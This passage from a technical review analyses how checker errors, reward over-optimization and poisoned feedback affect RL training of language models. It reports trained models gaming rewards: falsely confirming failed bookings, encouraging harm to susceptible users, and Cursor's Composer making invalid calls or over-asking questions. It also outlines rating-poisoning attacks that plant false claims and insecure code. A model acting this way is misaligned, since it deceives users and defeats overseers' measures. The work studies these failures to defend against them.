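| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the fixed-rate correction did worse than no correction. The flips depended on the features of each pair, but rDPO assumes every pair is equally likely to be flipped.

The results in the right-hand column are probably optimistic. Xu and colleagues created the flips with a logistic model that used the same kinds of features as their flip estimator, and flipped every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. They restricted the estimator to length so that the two would not match exactly, but the flips still followed the sort of regular pattern it was built to find. On the data with no flips added, their method's answers were no better than plain DPO's, with win rates of 66.9% and 67.0% against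 the starting model.

A badly trained flip estimator can also do harm. On another dataset with 20% flips, accuracy was 97–99% when the estimator had a warm-up period before it influenced the language model. Without the warm-up, accuracy was 77–85%, compared with 83.5% for plain DPO.

### When the model produces its own training data

In the methods so far, the outputs and labels exist before training starts. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes the answers itself and an automatic checker rewards them, for example by comparing a result with an answer key or running unit tests on code. In a common version, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same question and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, in proportion to

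advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Rad and colleagues worked out how checker mistakes affect this process. A good attempt receives an average reward of TPR, and a bad one receives FPR. Subtracting the group average leaves only the gap between the two rewards, J. Dividing by the standard deviation, *sd*, gives good attempts an average lead of J/*sd* over bad ones.

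Now let *b* be the share of the model's attempts at a question that are bad. The training step changes the log-odds of a bad attempt by an amount proportional to −*b*(1 − *b*) × J/*sd*. Turning log-odds back into a share multiplies this by *b*(1 − *b*) again, so

rate of change of *b* = −(learning rate) × (J / *sd*) × [*b*(1 − *b*)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows until the model is always wrong if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive only slows learning, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

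The delay is longer near the end of training. With a perfect checker, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps. If the checker rejects some good answers, the share falls only as 1/*t*, so cutting the remaining errors to a tenth means multiplying the number of steps by about ten instead of about three.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the models solved these shares of new problems at the first attempt:

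| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The collapse in the last row supports the claim about direction. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged has weaker support, because the runs ended while the noisier models were still behind. It also fails in a common set-up, which the same paper analyses, where developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then settles where reward and penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more bad answers at that point.

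The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the formula also includes *sd*. When most attempts are bad, a checker that never accepts a bad answer gives out few rewards, so *sd* is small and each reward has more effect. At a success rate of 13%, learning under the idealised formula is about 2.3 times as fast with that checker as with the one that accepts 70% of bad answers.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance when the checker was wrong about every attempt at a question. Reversing every verdict in a group of attempts reverses every advantage, so if this happens to a share *e* of groups, the average signal is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and this factor is again J. Qwen3-8B, trained on short Python problems, stayed within one point of clean training when up to 20% of groups were reversed. The 95% interval at 20% runs from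 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Performance dropped substantially when 40% or more of groups were reversed.

If noise only scales the training signal by J, dividing the signal by J is equivalent to taking larger steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes one published correction for reinforcement learning as effectively a change in the learning rate.

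In both sets of experiments, the researchers drew new flips whenever the model returned to a question, so a verdict that was wrong one time was likely to be right the next. A mistake in an answer key would be repeated every time the model returned to that question.

### Answer keys that stay wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) first checks a surprising 2025 result from Shao and colleagues, who reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. The "wrong" answers were ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced and an automatic check had rejected. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and sometimes the check had rejected the right answer because it was written in a different notation.

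They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists, and used a GPT-5 judge to catch differences in format. This removed 16.4% of the data. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 judge decisions, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%.

After training on the 12,769 remaining problems, all with truly wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several tries per problem, it solved fewer than before training.

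The loss rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms, including one that corrected for label noise using the true error rate. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels.

Zhu and Kang also tested real mistakes, using BIRD, a public dataset of questions paired with database queries that people wrote to answer them. In a random sample of 600 training examples, they found and corrected errors in 372 (62%), with one author proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original sample than on the corrected one. The noise correction did not help consistently here either, and on one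 model, GPT-OSS-120B, it did significantly worse than plain GRPO. This experiment is their most relevant to practice because the errors are natural and accuracy fell in several model families.

### One average, opposite effects

The "rate or fate" formula describes a single question, and this suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. Consider a question whose key is wrong. The checker rejects every right answer, so TPR = 0. It accepts a bad answer only if it matches the key. If *m* is the share of the model's bad answers that match, FPR = *m*, so on this question

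J = 0 − *m* = −*m*

Suppose 30% of keys are wrong in this way, *m* is one half, and the checker makes no mistakes on the other questions. The average J is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, which looks safe, but training rewards the wrong answer every time on the questions with wrong keys. If the flips were redrawn each time instead, J would be 0.55 on every question and the model would learn the right answer to all of them.

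The value of *m* depends on the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. An inactive label gives every attempt a reward of zero, so J = 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An active label makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

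Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. They made inactive labels out of strings that the model was unlikely to write, and active ones out of wrong answers that it had just given. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks and over three tests in other subjects:

| Wrong labels | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
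| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm in every row, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training, which fits the sign of J. But between 30% and 70% the difference in maths was under two points, much smaller than expected if half of the questions were teaching the model mistakes. The test was also harsher than an ordinary faulty answer key, because the active labels changed to match the model's current mistakes.

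*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives stronger evidence against a simple question-by-question reading. The study replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which should make J clearly negative on those questions. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most combinations of model and subject still did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% replaced, but at 50% Llama got worse, as did Qwen on graph problems.

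The missing piece is that questions are not independent. A model that learns algebra from correctly labelled questions also becomes more likely to solve a mislabelled one. Yang and colleagues observed this directly, since early in training the model's most common answer became more accurate on mislabelled questions at nearly the same pace as on the others. In their simplified theory, the right answer gains ground on mislabelled questions as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

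threshold = *c* × *G* / (*c* × *G* + *W*)

where *G* and *W* are the strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong labels, and *c* measures how much of the learning carries over between questions. If the signals are equally strong and half of the learning carries over, the threshold is one third. It would be lower for a model or subject with less carry-over, which may be why Llama did worse.

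A negative J on some questions therefore explains why fixed wrong answers do more damage than redrawn flips, but the outcome also depends on the amount of noise, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies. Zhu and Kang found their largest losses when 50%, 62% or 100% of the training labels were wrong. When 10% were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points, close to what the more optimistic studies found.

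Two of Zhu and Kang's results still do not fit the formula. When every key was wrong in a way the model could reproduce, the formula predicts that accuracy should fall towards zero, but on a single try the model did better than before training. It may have improved by learning the expected answer format. When they used random whole numbers as labels, which the model would rarely produce, J should have been close to zero and training should have done little, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model.

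*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and also concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than its frequency. The survey suggests that independent random flips, drawn afresh each time, are a poor model of real checkers' mistakes. In one study it cites, wrongful rejections had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of that. Gupta and Joshi also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them before. This weakens any result that rests on that model and benchmark alone. One of Zhu and Kang's results does, although Zhu and Kang found similar losses on newer tests.

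The average can also hide differences between kinds of answer. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that made mistakes according to a fixed rule. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format, and learning was only delayed. When it accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers, and nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50. Improvement then stalled, because a model can't learn from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

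### Estimating the error rates

All of these corrections need the checker's error rates. The safest source is a set of cases with known true outcomes. For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi describe a method by El Mansouri and colleagues that estimated the error rates on such a set and raised maths scores by up to 6.7 points. Cai and colleagues instead had a small second model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, to estimate how many were correct. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

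The rates can also be estimated from the unreliable labels alone. As the first section showed, the approval rate is FPR + J × *s*, where *s* is the chance that an output is good. A model trained to predict the checker's labels should therefore give probabilities between FPR, for outputs that are certainly bad, and TPR, for those that are certainly good, so its lowest and highest predictions estimate the two rates. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, proved that the probability of the noisy label is an upper bound on the flip rate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) lists several estimators that use the range of predicted scores.

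The method requires some clear-cut cases. Suppose the 90/20 checker labels outputs whose chance of being good ranges from 10% to 90%. The predictions then range from 27% to 83%, and the developer estimates J as 0.56 instead of 0.7.

Overestimating the error rate leads to overcorrection. Suppose all outputs are good, a checker flips 20% of labels each way, and a model is trained on the corrected logarithmic loss. If the developer assumes the true rate of 20%, the model learns to state 100% confidence that an output is good. If the developer assumes 10%, it learns to state 87.5%, which is too cautious but better than the 80% it would state without correction. If the developer assumes 30%, the loss falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%, so training rewards increasingly extreme confidence. When the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to err on the low side.

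A wrong assumption about the pattern of mistakes can do more damage than a wrong error rate. Zhu and Kang supplied the exact error rate, but the correction still failed because the mistakes were tied to particular questions.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) showed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer's observations during this kind of training are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee reducing them without losing correct ones. A wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a right one. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and adding the results to the training signal. This lowers the probability of accepted errors and raises that of correct answers, provided the audits affect training more strongly than the faulty rewards do.

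### Repairing the labels

If the mistakes are in a fixed dataset, the most direct remedy is to find and correct them, as Zhu and Kang did by hand for the 600 database queries. Yang and colleagues automated part of this work by using the model's own answers. Their method trains the model on the original labels for the first few passes through the data. It then replaces a label with the model's most common answer to that question if that answer has become more common over successive passes and has also been the most common one over the training history.

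With half of the labels wrong, the method raised the average maths score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong labels were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. More than 90% of the replacement labels were correct, but dropping either condition cut that accuracy by about 20 points. Ignoring the labels and rewarding agreement with the majority answer from the start gave an average score of only 36.9, so the labels were useful even with half of them wrong. The method helps little when correct labels are scarce. With 90% active wrong labels, the model scored 25.1, barely above its score of 24.8 before training.

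## When training teaches the model to win good ratings instead of doing good work

The corrections in the previous section assume that the checker's error rates are fixed. Training can change those rates without changing the checker, by moving the model's answers towards the cases the checker gets wrong. Suppose the 90/20 checker from the first section is a judge that grades a support assistant, and the bad answers it accepts are mostly ones that sound confident. Training then rewards the confident tone along with the good answers, so the assistant uses that tone more often. Once every bad answer sounds confident, the judge accepts most of them, and its J falls from 0.7 towards zero while the approval rate rises.

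Researchers call it *over-optimization* when training keeps raising a measured score that no longer tracks the true outcome. A related term, *reward hacking*, means raising the reward without doing the task better.

### How much of a selected gain is real

The simplest model of the problem is

score = true quality + error

where the error is independent of quality. Picking the highest scores favours good answers, but it also favours lucky ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution. Measured from the average,

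expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain from selection is real, but if the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

Suppose the true quality of answers and the error in their scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. On average, that answer has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8, while a perfect checker would have picked an answer with a quality of 2.5. With 10,000 answers, the top score is about 5.4 and that answer's quality is about 2.7. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but the score overstates it by more.

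Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* one, the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. As a rough illustration, suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds an enormous bonus of random size to its score. The top-scoring of 10 answers is free of the bug about 99% of the time. Among 10,000 answers, around ten have the bug, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Its true quality is only average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality.

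Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found little sign of heavy tails. A thumbs-up or a pass/fail test cannot have heavy tails, because the reward takes only two values. But light tails guarantee safety only if the error is independent of quality. In a counterexample from the same researchers, the checker is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about middling ones, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to middling answers that the checker happened to overrate, and average true quality never gets more than one standard deviation above its starting point.

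### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then used these to score a GPT-3 model's answers. They either picked the highest-scoring of *n* answers or trained the GPT-3 model by reinforcement learning. In both cases, the large reward model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

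They described the curve in terms of the distance from the starting model. The usual measure is *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(probability now / probability at the start) over the answers that the trained model gives. With *d* as its square root, the formulas that fitted were

best of *n*: true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

reinforcement learning: true score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

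Here α reflects the initial benefit and β how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors outweighed the benefit more slowly. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

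Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed error cannot produce the fall.

A judge's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories that a judge preferred, and scored the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter reference judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak score than models trained with judges that answered at once. One reasoning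 judge produced better results at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

The reference judge was itself an answer-at-once judge, which weakens this evidence. A different large judge rated the stories from the answer-at-once side higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from that side opened with the same line.

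### Singling out the users who reward bad answers

A single judge rated every answer in those experiments. Real users differ from one another, and what they write often shows how. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training does with such differences. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and put it in four simulated settings:

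| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What training produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encouragement and practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | False confirmations, or doubts about the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Advice that left out the risks |
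| Political questions | Agreement | Strong agreement with extreme views |

In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model produced each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the new version in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first every user gave this kind of feedback, which is implausible for therapy. The researchers therefore made most therapy users independent people who did not reward harmful support, and described the rest as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while treating everyone else properly.

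The per-question J from the previous section explains why the other 98% offered so little protection. Suppose J is 0.8 for most users and −0.8 for the susceptible 2%. The average is 0.77, so the checker looks very good. But if the conversation reveals which kind of user is present, training can treat the two groups as two different questions, and it rewards the wrong answer for the smaller group. Williams and colleagues made the difference easy to detect by including it in each user's background, though the effect persisted when no one was described as gullible in the text.

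The first of two attempted remedies was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests could miss the behaviour even without the safety data. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour.

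The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this. In two other settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. A filter is also an imperfect checker, so training on the conversations it passes reinforces the harmful behaviour it misses.

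The researchers simulated all the users and decided what those users would reward. The experiments therefore show that training can find a small susceptible group, but we don't know how many real users would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

### Retraining a coding agent on live use

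Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on feedback from real users in a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 that the cycle is short so that the feedback comes from almost the same model as the one being trained. Older feedback makes it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. The training brought small gains in kept edits and user satisfaction, but it also produced two reward hacks.

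Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The same problem can arise wherever a developer penalises clear failures but drops unclear cases.

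In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits, so Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. A good agent asks when a request is ambiguous, but this reward function kept favoring questions no matter how often Composer asked them, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the function.

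Thumbs-up data can bias a model toward long answers and flattery. *CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 account of improving chat models in production, reports that users gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and this favoured flattery like that in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The team stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which makes the chat model less likely to learn to exploit their errors.

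Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. In live training, a programmer with work to finish notices that the code is wrong, so each hack acts as a bug report. Cursor saw unexpected reward hacking in simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, where it removed features from working codebases and rewarded the model for making the features' tests pass again.

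The half of Cursor's argument about real users depends on whether they notice a failure and object to it. Programmers often do, but the customers in the booking experiment could not see the failed tool call, and the susceptible therapy users liked the harmful replies. In both cases, a live comparison would show fewer complaints, so the update would look like an improvement. Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for code that visibly breaks, but much weaker for advice, companionship or work that the user cannot check. For these uses, a developer needs a measure that training does not use, broken down by type of user, because harm to 2% of users barely changes an average.

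### Balancing several rewards

Meta ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose hearts because they were plentiful at Meta's scale, clearly positive, and more common among users who were still active in their second week.

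The team trained a reward model, Love, on a million examples to predict hearts. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 in every run, while the team varied the weight on Love. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
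| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The gain in the middle row is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes, even though saying goodbye sooner does not make a conversation go well. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

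Across ten versions of the chatbot that predated this training, the Love predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But the developers had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so they could not tell from the correlation what would happen once they did.

The other two rewards limited the damage but didn't prevent it. One reason may be that each reward scored its own set of prompts, so an early goodbye could score well on the Love prompts without losing points for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. That would stop charm from making up for a lack of helpfulness, as it can in a weighted sum. Adding a reward protects only against failures that it detects and the others miss, for the same reason that nine judges who tend to miss the same errors are worth about two votes.

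### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to a reference version whose answers resemble those the checker learned from. Meta also used this penalty, but "bye" still became more common in its model's answers.

The penalty did even less in the 2022 experiments. At any distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping too early also misses possible improvement. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit step by step to a fiftieth of its original strength, the peak rating from the reference judge rose from 357 to 1,122, and the loosest setting was the best one they tried.

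A limit on KL divergence from the reference model can also fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average score by at least 1 by giving an answer that scores above *t* once in every *t* answers. If the reference model scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, this requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 at *t* = 100 and 0.002 at *t* = 10,000, so rarer and more extreme hacks require less divergence. With a normal distribution, the required divergence grows instead, to about 5 at *t* = 10. Capping the reward prevents this, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

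How far a model can safely move depends on how much the checker has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in an idealised setting the gain in true quality is at most roughly

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(*p* × *M*)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* answers, and even the best of that many random draws is only moderately above average. The limit *K* should therefore grow with log(*p* × *M*). If *p* is 1, a thousand comparisons support a distance of about 7 and 300,000 support about 13. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion.

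Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, even after random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. They selected among ready-made answers instead of training a model, and did not test errors that always lean the same way.

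### Rechecking the highest-scoring answers

A developer can keep updating the checker instead of holding the model back. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add β × *d* × log *k* to the true score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

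In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Measuring a proposal's effect requires a real training run, so a second model predicted the effect from the records of 100 past experiments, and that prediction served as the reward. When the records stayed fixed, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. For one family of models, it predicted that an optimizer change would help when the change did harm. The share of the first model's proposals for that family that included this change rose from 30% to 79%.

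In the other version, Lin and colleagues paused training several times, ran real experiments on the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the results to the records. The predictor's accuracy stayed at 61% or above, and the harmful optimizer change fell to 8% of proposals. The choice of what to check mattered. These are the average improvements on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte, with 200 real experiments in each case:

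| How the second 100 experiments were chosen | Average improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Highest-rated proposals during training | 17.1 |
| Random proposals during training | 10.8 |
| Random experiments before training | 14.8 |

Over-optimization does its damage in the highest-rated outputs, so reviewing them finds the worst rating errors quickly. Estimating how often the system succeeds overall still requires a random sample, because the highest-rated outputs contain a disproportionate share of overrated cases.

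### Waiting for later outcomes

Some hacks work only because users rate the model before they can see whether it did the job. A customer who has just been told that her flight is booked gives a thumbs-up, but she would rate the model very differently if she got to the airport and found no booking. Waiting for the outcome, however, means a long delay for a model that is updated often. The customer in the refund example learned the truth after nine days, and a model that changes every five hours would go through 43 versions in that time.

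Cursor currently receives feedback within an hour of most edits. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Meta's team suggests exploring retention (whether users come back) as a signal, but warns that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

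A later outcome can also reward the wrong behaviour. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot returns every week, so training on retention could encourage the kind of dependence that Williams and colleagues gave their simulated susceptible users. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A record of whether the airline issued a ticket is safer, because the model can't get a ticket issued by charming the customer.

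## Users who give false feedback on purpose

The simulated users in the previous section rewarded bad answers because they liked them. In poisoning, people deliberately give false ratings to change what the system learns. Methods that correct for honest errors do not address poisoning.

Attackers differ in how much they control. A dishonest annotator controls only the labels and can reverse verdicts on existing answers. A chatbot user also writes the prompts and so decides what the rated answers are about. Someone with many accounts can make one person's opinion look like the opinion of many. Attackers also differ in their aims. One may want the model to repeat a single false claim, another may want to make it worse in general, and a company may want its product to rise in a public ranking. Attackers can also exploit a system's trust in its inputs by planting documents in a retrieval store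 or by falsely reporting whether a forecast's stated range contained the true value.

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016, after a group of users got it to post racist messages. Many of those posts repeated what users had typed, so Tay is a better example of how fast a crowd finds a weakness than of poisoned training. Spam filters are a closer precedent because they learn from users' reports. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. In 2022, Meta researchers who wanted to train chatbots on public conversations tried to separate helpful users from trolls. Judging users by all their messages worked better than judging each message alone, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly.

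### Planting a false claim through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim in a language model. They simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate the replies but not edit them. The attacker got the model to state the false claim some of the time and gave those replies good ratings.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker. One false claim was that an invented animal exists. When the model had to choose between that claim and the truth, it chose the claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version left the model at about chance and the stronger one made it moderately favor the falsehood. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general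 knowledge, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

The same method raised the rate at which the model chose a fake financial headline from 34% to 80.7%. It also taught the model an insecure way of connecting to websites, which the model then used in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

Planting facts worked much less well for open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which up to 40% were false, the model still used its earlier knowledge to answer open-ended questions about the animal and the headlines. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, 16% of its answers contained the planted content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the insecure code spread more easily because the model had already learned the pattern, and training only had to make the model favor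 it. If so, bad patterns that a model has already learned are a greater risk than invented facts.

The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of open answers. The paper calls the two effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% with KTO. The team did not attack a commercial system, where the company may filter ratings before training on them.

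### The share of false ratings and their number

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of honest feedback in the financial news experiment. When only 1% of the ratings were false (100 among 10,000 honest ones), the model still chose the fake headline 73% of the time. They concluded that the absolute number of false ratings matters more than their share. They argue that this is because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings about other subjects barely counteract them.

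By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of false preference pairs an attacker must add to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

The two findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on the share of false ratings on the subject under attack. Suppose an obscure company receives 100 false ratings and five honest ones. The attacker then supplies 95% of the evidence about it, and another 10,000 honest ratings of recipes and travel plans don't change that share. An attacker who wants to change how the model answers everyday questions has to outweigh many honest ratings of the same questions, and each new honest rating increases the number of false ones needed. A large volume of feedback therefore protects popular subjects much better than obscure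 ones.

### The cost of a limited number of lies

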